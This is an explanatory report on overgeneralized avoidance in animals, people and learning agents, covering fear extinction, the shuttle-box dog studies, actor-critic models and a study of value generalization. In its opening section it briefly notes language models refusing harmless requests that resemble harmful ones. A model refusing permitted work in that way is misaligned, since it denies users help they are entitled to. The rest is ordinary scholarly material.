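# Overgeneralized Avoidance in Learning Agents and What Fear Extinction Research Teaches About Reversing It

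## Avoidance, generalization and extinction: the terms and the problem

Overgeneralized avoidance means avoiding things whose true chance of doing harm is too low to justify what is lost by avoiding them. For example, a person who is badly bitten by one dog may then keep away from all dogs. Avoiding that dog is useful, since it may bite again. Avoiding the others adds very little safety and keeps the person away from parks, friends with pets and perhaps the shortest way to work. The avoidance also tends to last, because someone who never goes near a dog has no chance to learn that most dogs are harmless.

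Psychologists have studied this pattern in animals, in healthy volunteers and in patients with anxiety disorders. Computer scientists find versions of it in programs that learn by trial and error, and in language models that refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The two fields use different terms for much the same events, and this report uses both.

### Fear, avoidance, generalization, extinction

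Pavlovian fear conditioning is the laboratory version of learning to fear dogs after a bite. *Understanding clinical fear and anxiety through the lens of human fear conditioning* (Beckers, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which an experimenter presents something neutral, such as a tone or a coloured circle, and follows it with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock. After enough pairings, the tone alone produces signs of fear. Rodents freeze, while people sweat slightly, startle more easily and report that they expect the shock. The tone is the conditioned stimulus (CS) and the shock is the unconditioned stimulus (US); for the bitten person, the sight of the dog is the CS and the bite is the US. Experiments with people usually include two cues, a CS+ that predicts the shock and a CS- that never comes with it, so that researchers can see whether a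 participant tells danger from safety. People can also acquire such a fear by watching a dog attack someone else or by hearing about an attack.

*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (Ball and Gunaydin, 2022) defines avoidance as any behaviour that reduces contact with unpleasant or threatening situations. It can be active, like crossing the street when a dog appears, or passive, like never going to the park. Active avoidance requires learning that a cue predicts harm and that a particular action prevents it. Fear and avoidance often occur together, but a person can keep avoiding something out of habit when little fear is left. Studies of active avoidance in rodents and people implicate the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the striatum.

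Generalization is the spread of a learned response to stimuli that resemble the trained one. Someone bitten by a large brown dog will probably be more alarmed by another large brown dog than by a dachshund. The generalization gradient is the curve that shows how the response changes with similarity to the trained stimulus. A steep gradient means that fear is mostly limited to things very similar to the original danger, and a flat one means that it extends to things that have little in common with that danger. Some generalization is necessary, because no two encounters are identical and a learner that treated each dog as a new kind of object would learn nothing from the bite.

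Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the cue occurs repeatedly without the harm. The word also refers to the procedure that causes the decline, such as twenty visits to a neighbour whose dog sits quietly each time. Exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what they fear, is a related clinical treatment. Beckers and colleagues explain that avoidance can block extinction in two ways. The person may never meet the dog, or may meet it while taking a precaution, such as holding a stick, and credit the stick for the uneventful visit.

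### The same events in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. Harm is negative reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on under its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

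An agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. A simple method is the update

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

where V is the current estimate for the state that the agent has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V′ is its estimate for the state it has reached. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that gap the agent corrects at once. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the idea with a commuter who expects a drive of 30 minutes, sees rain on reaching the car and raises the estimate to 40. The commuter can correct the first estimate there and then, without waiting to get home.

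For example, suppose an agent walks past dogs and learns with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Its estimate for the state "dog within reach" starts at 0. The dog bites, which gives a reward of −10. The walk then ends, so V′ is 0. The prediction error is −10 + 0 − 0 = −10, and the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.

On the next walk the agent sees a dog some way off and goes up to it. Nothing bad happens as it moves from "dog in sight" to "dog within reach", but the new state is worth −5. The error is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so "dog in sight" drops from 0 to −2.25, and the negative value has spread to an earlier warning sign. Then the dog does nothing. The error is now 0 − (−5) = +5, and "dog within reach" recovers from −5 to −2.5. A few more quiet encounters would bring it close to zero, which corresponds to extinction.

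If the agent had turned round on seeing the dog, the second correction would not have happened. The update changes the estimate only for a state the agent has actually been in, so "dog within reach" would have stayed at −5 for as long as the agent kept turning round. Agents therefore need to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best. In many models, a setting called the temperature controls how often they do this. An agent with a high temperature keeps trying options with poor estimates, while one with a low temperature repeats whatever has worked. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that people with anxiety disorders may behave like agents with a low temperature and repeat the actions that spared them something unpleasant before.

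Whether an agent generalizes depends on how it stores its estimates. If it keeps a table with a separate entry for each state, a bite from one dog changes only one entry. Most practical agents instead compute their estimates from features of the state, such as size, colour or location, so an update after one bite shifts the estimate for every state that shares those features.

### When avoidance is too broad

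Needless avoidance is not always a mistake. Suppose that approaching something safe gains B, approaching something dangerous loses L, and staying away brings neither gain nor loss. If the chance of danger is p, approaching has an expected payoff of (1 − p)B − pL. That falls below zero, and avoidance becomes the better choice, whenever

p > B/(B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%. A learner is therefore right to avoid a kind of dog that bites in 2% of encounters, even though the avoidance will turn out to have been unnecessary in 98 of 100 cases. This means a high count of false alarms doesn't prove overgeneralization. At the same stakes, it would be a mistake to avoid a kind of dog that bites once in 10,000 encounters. The threshold rises with the value of a safe encounter, which the learner gives up by avoiding. If that value is 11 instead of 1, the threshold is 10%.

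The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse made the biological form of this argument and called it the smoke detector principle. People put up with alarms set off by burnt toast because a detector that stayed silent in a real fire would be far worse. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies this to anxiety, pain, cough and vomiting, defences that do little harm compared with the dangers they guard against. In his example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%, which is the same threshold as before. Nesse counts the calories used in fleeing whether or not the lion is there, so his 100 corresponds to B and his 10,000 to B + L.

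A false-alarm rate of 99% strictly holds only for noises right at the threshold, since louder noises are more likely to be lions, though Nesse concludes that it applies to all the animal's flights. The share over all flights depends on how well the cue separates danger from safety and on how common danger is. Nesse had already worked through some cases in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), where the noise levels from harmless and dangerous sources form two overlapping bell curves. If the harm is ten times as bad as the defence and half of all cues come from real danger, about 37% of responses under the best threshold are false alarms. If the harm is a thousand times as bad and one cue in ten comes from real danger, the figure is 89%.

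The principle justifies the bitten person's caution given the evidence they have now, but not declining to get more evidence when that takes little risk or effort. Nesse expects thresholds to shift with experience. He treats extinction as one way that repeated harmless encounters make a defence harder to trigger, but an animal that flees every time does not have those encounters.

Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, calculated what the best possible learner would do about this. Their learner is a fox that finds one burrow after another. Digging up a rabbit gains 1, digging up a badger loses 1, and walking on gains nothing. A quarter of the burrows hold badgers in good territory and three quarters do in bad territory, and the fox starts out treating the two territories as equally likely. Because the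 gain and loss are equal, a burrow considered on its own is worth digging only if the chance of a badger is below one half.

If the first burrow holds a badger, the fox should put the chance of bad territory at 3/4, which makes the chance of a badger in the next burrow 5/8. Taken alone, that burrow is not worth digging. The optimal fox digs anyway, because finding a rabbit would raise the chance of many profitable burrows later. The one-off formula leaves out the value of this information.

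Even so, the fox gives up for good once it has found two more badgers than rabbits. In good territory the chance of ever having that much bad luck is (1/4 ÷ 3/4)² = 1/9, and Meacham and Bergstrom find that 11.1% of foxes there end up believing the territory is probably bad. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad territory make the opposite mistake, since a fox that is too hopeful keeps digging and soon meets more badgers. A more optimistic rule would earn less on average. When every test risks a full-sized loss, even a good policy therefore leaves some learners wrongly fearful. That defence weakens as tests become less risky, and watching a leashed dog from behind a fence carries almost no risk.

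The threshold formula also evaluates each decision in isolation. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that uses one unit of energy per time step, gains two when it forages, and must accumulate ten to reproduce. In their model, the animal should flee less readily where predators are more common, because fleeing drains its reserves and only postpones the same risk. The usual theory predicts the opposite, and that prediction returns if fleeing leaves reserves untouched. Even so, the model shows that the burden of avoidance can grow with the number of occasions for it, as when someone steps around every dog in a city every day rather than just one.

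### Three separate questions

Beckers and colleagues imagine two outcomes for a driver who has had a crash at an intersection. The driver might stay tense at that intersection through many safe crossings yet drive everywhere else without trouble. Or the tension there might fade with practice while the driver still avoids every unfamiliar road. These examples are speculative, but they show that how widely a fear spreads can vary independently of how long it lasts, and a remedy for one may do little for the other.

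Avoidance can spread because a single dog bite doesn't show which features of the situation mattered. They could be the breed, the size, the owner or the open gate. The learner has to guess, and it has reason to guess broadly when missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm. It may also fail to notice differences between safe and dangerous situations, or have had too few safe examples to learn them.

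Avoidance can persist because someone lacks contact with the feared thing, or because they credit the precaution for their safety. Relief can also reward the avoidance itself, as Mowrer's two-factor theory holds. Ball and Gunaydin add habit. In their example, someone checks the locks at first to prevent burglary, then for the relief it brings, and eventually just because leaving home triggers the checking. More evidence of safety should help someone who overestimates the danger, but it may do much less for a habit that no longer depends on any estimate of danger.

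Simply making a learner bolder reduces false alarms but increases misses. Similarly, cough medicine is usually safe, but Nesse notes that suppressing cough too far after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Better discrimination between dangerous and harmless cases avoids most of this trade-off, so it can narrow avoidance without removing protection. When Nesse doubled the distance between the two bell curves in the example with 89% false alarms, false alarms fell to 65% of responses, and the animal still missed fewer than one danger in a thousand. However, safe experience does not always sharpen discrimination in this way, since extinction with one harmless lookalike may not carry over to the next. A fair test of any remedy therefore has to count both the harmless cases the learner now approaches and the dangerous ones it still avoids, because a learner that had lost all fear of dogs would get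 a perfect score on the first count alone.

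## Dogs that kept avoiding after the shocks had stopped

In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne published one of the best-known demonstrations of avoidance that continues after its cause is gone. They trained dogs in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier that a dog can jump over. Ten seconds after a warning signal, a strong electric shock came through the floor on the dog's side. The dog could end the shock by jumping over the barrier, or prevent it by jumping within the ten seconds. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes the signal as a light in this experiment and a buzzer in a second one, which Solomon and Wynne published with Leon Kamin the same year.

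Solomon recalled in *Punishment*, an address from 1963, that many dogs in the shuttle box began to avoid the shock reliably after only 5 to 15 training trials. The experimenters then switched the shock off, and the dogs went on jumping. Melzack (1954) reported in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* that the jumping in the study with Kamin continued unchanged through all 200 test trials.

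The dogs' fear did not last as long as their jumping. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne timed both the jump and the autonomic response, the bodily arousal that accompanies fear. About ten trials after a dog had learned to avoid the shock, it was jumping before the arousal began. Most of the dogs kept jumping long after every sign of arousal had disappeared.

The dogs may not have been making a mistake. A jump takes little effort, and the shock was severe. If a shock is 1,000 times as bad as a jump, jumping is the better choice whenever the chance of a shock is above 0.1%, by the same reasoning as in Nesse's lion example. A dog would need a lot of evidence to put the chance that low, and 200 successful jumps provide none, because a dog that leaves in the first few seconds has the same experience whether or not the shock is still connected.

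How stubbornly an animal keeps avoiding depends a lot on the response it has to make. Solomon compared the shuttle box with experiments in which animals avoided shock by flexing a paw. In Harold Schlosberg's rats, each successful flexion made the next one less likely. A few new shocks would bring the response back for a while, but the rats never avoided more than 30% of the shocks. Dogs that had to flex a foreleg took roughly 200 to 600 trials to avoid 20 shocks in a row. A shock forces the paw up within about a third of a second, whereas jumping a barrier is slower and more deliberate. Solomon concluded that deliberate acts make better avoidance responses, and that the responses animals learned quickly also extinguished slowly.

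### Blocking and punishing the jump

Omitting the shock had not stopped the dogs from jumping, so Solomon, Kamin and Wynne used a sheet of glass to block the way over the barrier on some trials. The dog then had to stay where it was through the signal and past the moment when the shock used to come. This is an early form of response prevention, which therapists now use with people who have obsessive-compulsive disorder. The procedure worked with only a few dogs, and the others jumped again once the glass was gone.

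The experimenters also punished the jump by putting the shock on the far side of the barrier, so a dog could avoid it only by staying where it was. Most dogs jumped anyway, and at first many jumped faster than before. Using glass on some trials and punishment on others stopped most of the dogs from jumping.

Solomon regarded the failure of punishment as part of a general pattern. When an experimenter punishes an avoidance response with the same harm that established it, the response usually grows stronger at first, and it may or may not weaken later. J. M. Carlsmith trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished the running with either the same harm or the other one. Rats that received the unfamiliar punishment stopped running sooner, which suggests that using the same harm for training and punishment helps keep the response going. One possible reason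 is that a rat trained with shock takes another shock as a sign that the old danger is back, and runs as it learned to do.

These procedures used only one signal, which had once been followed by shock but no longer was, so they could not show whether a dog can give up needless jumps while keeping useful ones. A dog that had learned to sit still because jumping hurt might fail to escape if the original shock returned.

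### Mowrer's two-factor theory

Early psychologists thought avoidance was a Pavlovian reflex. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs flexed a leg at a signal that had come before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome. However, Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, while an avoidance response cancels the shock. This suggested that animals learn avoidance from its consequences, and raised the question of which consequence reinforces it. Krypotos and colleagues explain that behaviourists could not accept the natural answer, prevention of the shock, because it made an event that never happened the cause of the behaviour.

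Orval Mowrer proposed two-factor theory to get around this problem. The first factor is Pavlovian conditioning, in which the animal comes to fear the signal because it precedes shock. The second is learning from consequences. When the animal ends the signal or gets further away from it, its fear drops, and the relief reinforces whatever it did. The theory therefore relies only on events the animal experiences. In Mowrer's view, the animal acts to escape the signal, and avoids the shock only as a by-product.

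The theory has trouble explaining why dogs would jump 200 times after the shock is turned off. The signal is no longer followed by harm, so fear of it should extinguish. Without fear, the jump brings no relief to reinforce it, so the jumping should fade too. The timing of the arousal is a further problem, because a dog that jumps before its arousal begins cannot be jumping to reduce it. Melzack adds that animals still learned to avoid when Solomon and Wynne, and separately Frank Auld, used surgery or drugs to block the nerve fibres that carry signals of this arousal.

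Defenders of the theory replied that bodily arousal is a poor measure of fear. *Chapter 10 Summary*, part of an Oxford University Press textbook on learning, recommends defining fear as a central state or an expectancy, which an animal could have without a racing heart. A similar reply applies to Murray Sidman's experiments, in which rats learned to avoid shocks that came at fixed intervals with no warning signal. The passage of time could itself have become a signal that the rats feared.

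Solomon and Wynne suggested another repair to Mowrer's theory in 1954, called the conservation of anxiety. A dog that jumps at once leaves before its fear has time to develop, so the fear is never extinguished. If the dog is slow on some trial, the fear returns, and the relief of escaping strengthens the jump again. This weakens one argument against Mowrer, in which Krypotos and colleagues reason that repeated buzzers without shock should have extinguished the dogs' fear, and that the jumping must therefore have continued without it. A dog that jumps early has experienced only the first moments of the old situation, so its fear of the later ones may be intact.

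### How a preference can outlast fear

An account from reinforcement learning keeps most of Mowrer's theory and still explains why the dogs keep jumping. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) describes a method called the actor-critic, which has two parts that learn from the same prediction error. The critic estimates the value of each state. The actor stores a preference for each available action, which determines how likely the agent is to choose that action.

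A very negative value from the critic corresponds to fear in two-factor theory, and a positive prediction error after a jump corresponds to relief. Unlike in two-factor theory, the actor's preference is a separate quantity that changes only when there is a prediction error.

In a small example, the warning signal is one state with value V, and a shock is a reward of −10. The critic adds half of each prediction error to V, as in the earlier dog-bite example, and the actor adds a quarter of the error to its preference for the action just taken. V and the preferences start at zero. The agent stays put twice, is shocked both times, and then starts to jump.

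| Trial | Action and result | Prediction error | V afterwards | Preference for staying | Preference for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays, shock | −10 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | stays, shock | −5 | −7.5 | −3.75 | 0 |
| 3 | jumps, no shock | +7.5 | −3.75 | −3.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | jumps, no shock | +3.75 | −1.88 | −3.75 | 2.81 |
| 5 | jumps, no shock | +1.88 | −0.94 | −3.75 | 3.28 |
| After many more jumps | jumps, no shock | 0 | 0 | −3.75 | 3.75 |

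On trial 3 the agent receives no shock, but it expected −7.5, so the outcome is a large improvement on what it expected. Lloyd and Dayan stress this distinction between an outcome that is good and one that is merely better than expected. As the jumps continue, the critic learns that the signal is now followed by safety, and V climbs back to zero, which means the fear has gone. The prediction errors shrink as V rises, and the preference for jumping settles at 3.75.

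Now the experimenter disconnects the shock. The agent jumps and nothing happens, as it predicted, so the prediction error is zero and neither preference changes. If a softmax rule with a temperature of 1 turns preferences into choices, a gap of 7.5 between the two preferences means that the agent stays put about once in 1,800 trials. About nine in ten such agents would jump on all of the first 200 trials.

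The example may also explain why the glass barrier did so little. If the agent has to stay while V is zero and no shock comes, the prediction error is again zero and the preference for jumping doesn't change. After three punished jumps, the preference for jumping has dropped from 3.75 to −0.63, but it is still well above the preference for staying, which is −3.75, so the agent jumps on about 96% of trials. By then V has fallen to −8.75. If the barrier now forces the agent to stay and no shock comes, the prediction error is +8.75 and the preference for staying rises to −1.56. One more punished jump makes staying the preferred action. In this example neither method works quickly alone, but the combination does, as it did with most of the dogs. The example does not reproduce the burst of faster jumping when punishment began, because every punished jump makes the next one less likely.

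Some evidence from the brain supports the actor-critic model. Lloyd and Dayan report substantial evidence that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons resemble the prediction error when animals learn about rewards. Researchers associate the critic with the ventral striatum and, more tentatively, the actor with the dorsal striatum. Learning about harm is less well understood, and it is unclear how much of the same machinery it uses.

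The simple model may predict more persistent avoidance than dogs show, because it has no way for avoidance to wear off. Adding a small penalty for each jump helps a little. If the penalty is 0.5, the critic's estimate settles at −0.5, so staying safely turns out slightly better than predicted and adds 0.125 to the preference for staying. That is small compared with the preference gap of more than 7, and the agent gets it only if it stays.

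### A chain of moments leading to the shock

The example above treats the time between signal and shock as a single state. *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) divides it into a chain of states. The warning light comes on in State 1. If the agent does nothing, it moves through States 2 to 5 as time passes and receives the shock in State 6. It can jump to the safe side, States 7 to 11, for a small penalty.

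*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes the model alongside a rodent experiment that it has to account for. At first the rodents could not avoid the shock, which came about ten seconds after a light. Then the experimenters made it possible to jump to the other side and switched off the shock at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals jumped sooner and sooner after the light. They kept this up for many trials before it waned. After 270 trials without shock, they were staying on the once dangerous side past the time when the shock used to come.

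The early part of this result favours Mowrer. There were no more shocks for the jump to prevent, so the animals must have learned from something else, and the obvious candidate is escape from a signal they feared. The later part differs from the result with the dogs, which showed no change in 200 trials. But the rodents needed longer than 200 trials to change, so the two results are closer than they seem. The rodents had also never jumped while the shock was on, so their training differed from the dogs' training.

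In the model, repeated shocks at State 6 spread negative value back along the chain. With a shock of −10 and a discount factor of 0.9, State 6 is worth −10, State 5 is worth −9, and the values continue to shrink back to −6.6 at State 2 and −5.9 at State 1. (These numbers and those that follow are illustrations, not results from the published simulations.) Once the agent learns to jump from State 1, the value of that state recovers to near zero because it now leads to safety. The agent no longer enters States 2 to 6, so their values don't change. This makes precise the idea of conservation of anxiety, in which a dog that jumps promptly is calm at the signal because it never reaches the later moments it has learned to fear.

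Occasionally the agent jumps late, for example after entering State 2. Entering a state worth −6.6 is a bad surprise, which lowers State 1 from 0 to about −3. The jump to safety is then a good surprise, and if the agent corrects half the error, State 2 improves from −6.6 to −3.3. After a few more late jumps, State 2 is nearly neutral, so the agent lingers there more often and sometimes continues into State 3, where the same thing happens. Avoidance gradually moves later in the chain until the agent reaches State 6 and finds nothing there. Moutoussis and colleagues use this process to explain why the rodents' avoidance waned.

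This kind of correction depends little on whether the danger has passed. The estimated value of state 2 rises because the agent escaped from that state safely, and the estimate would have risen just as much with the shock still on. An agent facing a real shock would also jump later and later until it waited too long, got shocked and went back to jumping early. Schlosberg's rats went through a similar cycle, in which paw flexions faded with successful avoidance and returned after new shocks.

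Moutoussis and colleagues also simulated response prevention. The agent had first acquired strong avoidance, which rare late jumps were wearing down very slowly. They then made the jump unavailable and left the shock off, so that the agent had to pass through every state to the end. This shrank the negative values, and avoidance went on declining without further help when the jump became available again. The treatment only had to reduce the negative values enough that the agent sometimes stayed of its own accord and could learn the rest from experience.

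The same example shows why this may take patience. The agent finds out only at the end of the first blocked trial that no shock comes, so State 6 improves from −10 to −5 and States 2 to 5 do not change. The improvement then moves back along the chain by one state per trial. Meanwhile, the agent can no longer escape from State 1, so the value of State 1 moves toward the negative value of State 2. It falls from near zero to about −5.7 over the first five blocked trials and recovers to −0.9 only after fifteen. By then, staying looks slightly better than jumping, which carries a penalty of 0.5.

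A treatment that stopped after five blocked trials would therefore leave the agent more afraid of the signal than it was at the start. This is a second possible reason for the poor results with the glass barrier. It conflicts with the first, in which the agent learned nothing from blocked trials, however many there were. If the agent instead learns separately about each moment of the wait, a longer treatment with enough blocked trials should work without any punishment.

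### Why avoidance does not make a false belief grow

In the chain model, avoidance can preserve a false belief for a long time, but the belief eventually weakens. Moutoussis and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for explaining anxiety disorders by avoidance alone, because patients do not seem to recover gradually in the way that the rodents gradually stopped jumping. A disorder also has to develop before it can persist, and while it develops the fear increases, often in safe situations.

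Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the probability that a person gives to a situation being harmless, and let q be the chance of an uneventful visit if the situation is in fact dangerous. A harmless situation always gives an uneventful visit. After one such visit, the probability that the situation is harmless should be

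p / (p + q(1 − p)).

If p is strictly between zero and one and q is less than one, the result is larger than p. For example, suppose someone thinks a café has a 10% chance of being harmless, and expects one visit in five to pass quietly even if it is dangerous. They should raise the 10% to 36% after one quiet visit and to 74% after two. If they stay at home, the day is quiet whether or not the café is dangerous, so q is one and the formula returns p unchanged.

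Avoidance can therefore keep the probability unchanged, but it cannot lower it. While a fear is developing, people do not yet avoid the situation every time, and each visit should reassure them a little if the situation is safe. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that subtler precautions during a visit, such as keeping one's head down in the café, do not solve this problem. At worst, they make the visit uninformative, which has the same effect as staying at home.

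Something else must make such fears grow, and they suggest it is how people interpret harmless outcomes. A gambler who needs a six and rolls a five may feel that a six is coming soon, although the next roll doesn't depend on the last. An anxious person may similarly treat an uneventful outing as a near miss. They give the example of a patient they call Susie, who avoids coffee shops because she expects people there to mock her clothes. If a friend takes her to one and nobody mocks her, she could conclude that coffee shops are safer than she thought. But if she felt anxious throughout, she might instead conclude that something bad had almost happened.

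Susie is ignoring the possibility that the café is harmless, which sets p to zero in the formula, and no number of quiet visits can then raise it. If this is right, exposure alone may fail with some people, because each safe visit adds to the fear it was supposed to correct. Moutoussis and colleagues offered the idea as a hypothesis and proposed a test based on slot-machine experiments with gamblers. Healthy and anxiety-prone volunteers would play for outcomes that include large losses, clearly safe results and near misses in which they lose nothing. They predict that the brain's response to a near miss will resemble its response to an actual loss.

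## How avoidance spreads to similar stimuli in people

The dogs in the shuttle box avoided the same signal that had preceded a shock. To study how avoidance spreads to other signals, researchers use generalization stimuli, which look like the CS+ but are never paired with harm.

At least two processes could make someone avoid a stimulus that resembles one they learned to fear. A person bitten by an Alsatian may mistake a husky for an Alsatian. Or they may recognize the husky but still expect a bite, because part of what they learned about the Alsatian has carried over. Sharper eyesight would help only with the first problem. Norbury, Robbins and Seymour set out to measure the two processes separately in their 2018 paper, *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*.

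### Flowers that never caused pain

Norbury and colleagues tested 26 volunteers in a brain scanner and 482 people online. Participants saw flower-like shapes that differed only in how spiky they were. One shape was safe and two were dangerous. If a participant in the scanner did nothing when a dangerous shape appeared, a painful shock followed 80% of the time. Online participants lost 10 cents instead. Pressing an escape button always prevented the harm, but every five presses added one shock or one 10-cent loss at the end of the block. The best strategy was to press only for the dangerous shapes.

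On 8 of the 38 trials in each block, the shape was a lookalike, slightly more or less spiky than one of the dangerous shapes. No lookalike led to harm. The day before, the scanner group had compared pairs of shapes shown four seconds apart and received shocks for mistakes. The experimenters used the results to make lookalikes that each person could tell from the dangerous shape 75% of the time. Online participants all saw the same lookalikes, which the experimenters had based on a pilot group.

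Participants avoided the lookalikes more often than the safe shape and less often than the dangerous ones. The avoidance rate was 18 percentage points higher for lookalikes than for the safe shape in the scanner group, and 35 points higher in the online group. After the task, participants rated how likely each shape was to bring harm, and the ratings followed the same order.

| Group and measure | Safe shape | Lookalikes | Dangerous shapes |
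|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, trials avoided | 4% | 22% | 82% |
| Online, trials avoided | 28% | 63% | 83% |
| Scanner, expected harm (0–100) | 6 | 30 | 82 |
| Online, expected harm (0–100) | 21 | 63 | 81 |

The online group may have avoided more because its lookalikes were harder to recognize. Norbury and colleagues couldn't control how far people sat from their screens or whether they were paying attention. The online group also had a weaker general bias against pressing.

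Some of this avoidance was reasonable. A press was as bad as a fifth of a shock, while doing nothing in front of a dangerous shape was as bad as 0.8 of a shock on average, so pressing was worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above 25%. Dangerous shapes appeared on 20 trials per block and lookalikes on 8. Someone who could not tell which they were seeing should have put the chance of danger at 20/28, or 71%, and pressed.

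The averages also do not show that any learned value had spread. The scanner group avoided lookalikes about a quarter as often as dangerous shapes, as expected if they mistook a lookalike for its dangerous neighbour on a quarter of trials. To find out whether anything besides such mistakes contributed, Norbury and colleagues had to fit models to each person's sequence of choices.

### How learned value reaches a similar shape

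Their models are versions of the update rule from the first section. Each shape has a value V, the expected result of not pressing, which starts at zero. The outcome R is −1 for a shock or loss and 0 otherwise. When a participant does not press for shape i, the outcome changes the value of every shape j:

Vⱼ ← Vⱼ + κα(R − Vᵢ)Gⱼ

Gⱼ = exp(−(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here ρ is the spikiness of a shape on a scale from 0 to 1, and κα is the learning rate. G, the share of the update that reaches shape j, equals 1 for the shape on the screen and falls towards 0 as the difference in spikiness grows. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The learning rate changes with experience by the rule α ← η|R − Vᵢ| + (1 − η)α, so people learn faster after surprising outcomes. The constants κ and η differ from person to person.

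Mistaken identity enters separately, when the participant judges a lookalike:

perceived V = 0.75 × V of the lookalike + 0.25 × V of its dangerous neighbour

The chance of pressing is then

P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(−V − 0.2 − bias)))

where V is the perceived value for a lookalike, 0.2 is the price of a press, and β sets how strongly values determine choices. The bias is a general reluctance to press.

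Norbury and colleagues compared three models. The first includes only mistaken identity, the second adds value spread with a single width, and the third uses one width for harmful outcomes (σA) and another for uneventful ones (σN). The third fitted best in both the scanner and online groups. The probability that it was the most common model among participants was 82% in the scanner group and close to 100% online. The model predicted 87% of choices in the scanner and 85% online.

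σA was much larger than σN, averaging 0.752 against 0.028 in the scanner group and 0.695 against 0.057 online. In an example with the learning rate still at 0.5, a lookalike's spikiness differs from the dangerous shape's by 0.07, about the average in the experiment. With the scanner group's widths, 99.6% of the dangerous shape's update after a shock reaches the lookalike, but only 4% of the lookalike's update after an uneventful trial reaches the dangerous shape.

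| Event | V of dangerous shape | V of lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous shape, no press, shock | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Lookalike, no press, no shock | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Dangerous shape, no press, shock | −0.74 | −0.50 |

The last shock erases what the participant learned from the safe trial. A second lookalike is on the other side of the dangerous shape, 0.14 away from the first. The safe trial leaves its value at −0.50, and the next shock lowers it further. Extinction, which a later section covers, also has the problem that learning that one stimulus is safe doesn't spread to similar ones.

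Mistaken identity would have a smaller effect alone than with value spread. After the safe trial in the table, a participant who never spreads value gives the lookalike a value of 0, and possible confusion lowers this to 0.25 × (−0.50) = −0.125. With β = 10 and no bias, the chance of pressing is 32%. With value spread, the perceived value is 0.75 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × (−0.49) = −0.31, and the chance of pressing rises to 75%.

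With such a wide σA, the safe shape also takes on most of the bad value from each shock. But it appears ten times in every block, and people mostly don't press when they see it, so uneventful trials soon correct its value. Each lookalike appears only twice per block, and every press removes a chance to correct its value. This may be why avoidance of the lookalikes stayed fairly stable in the later blocks.

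Two further results support the idea that value spreads. Participants tended to avoid lookalikes more strongly on the side of a dangerous shape away from the safe one. Mistaken identity cannot produce this asymmetry, which researchers call peak shift. In the scanner, activity in the anterior insula and parts of the striatum also followed the spreading model's values more closely than mistaken identity could explain.

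In some participants, the visual cortex also came to respond to lookalikes more as it did to dangerous shapes. These people avoided lookalikes more and were worse at telling the shapes apart the next day. Norbury and colleagues found the link with next-day performance in an exploratory analysis of only 26 people, and the group's average ability to tell shapes apart did not get worse.

### Which symptoms go with a wider spread

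The online participants also completed questionnaires about anxiety, depression, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, apathy, impulsivity and a tendency to blame bad events on general causes. People with higher trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, had a larger σA. A one standard deviation increase in the anxiety score was associated with a 10.6% increase in width. Norbury and colleagues also grouped the 142 questionnaire items by how people answered them, and the corresponding increase was 11.0% for a factor that combined anxiety with intrusive thoughts.

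The spread was 22.9% narrower for each standard deviation increase in apathy. Norbury and colleagues had not expected this and called for a replication. The total scores for depression, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, impulsivity and general blame had no reliable relation to σA, and no score was related to σN. Anxious participants therefore seemed to generalize harm more widely, without any sign that they generalized safety less.

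The link with anxiety is modest. The standard deviation of σA across online participants was about a third of its average, so a difference of 11% explains little of the variation between people. A correlation from a single session also can't show whether wide generalization makes people anxious. The model also assumes 25% confusion for everyone. If some online participants had more trouble telling the shapes apart, their extra avoidance would inflate the estimate of value spread.

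*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (2026) addresses this concern by looking at individual ratings as well as averages. Someone who confuses two stimuli should give a high rating when they mistake the lookalike for the danger cue and a low one when they do not. A person who spreads value from the danger cue to the lookalike can have the same average but give middling ratings. The ratings roughly fit this distinction, with two peaks for some participants and a more even distribution for others. Poor discrimination alone best explained some people's gradients, but trait anxiety was again associated with a tendency to spread value.

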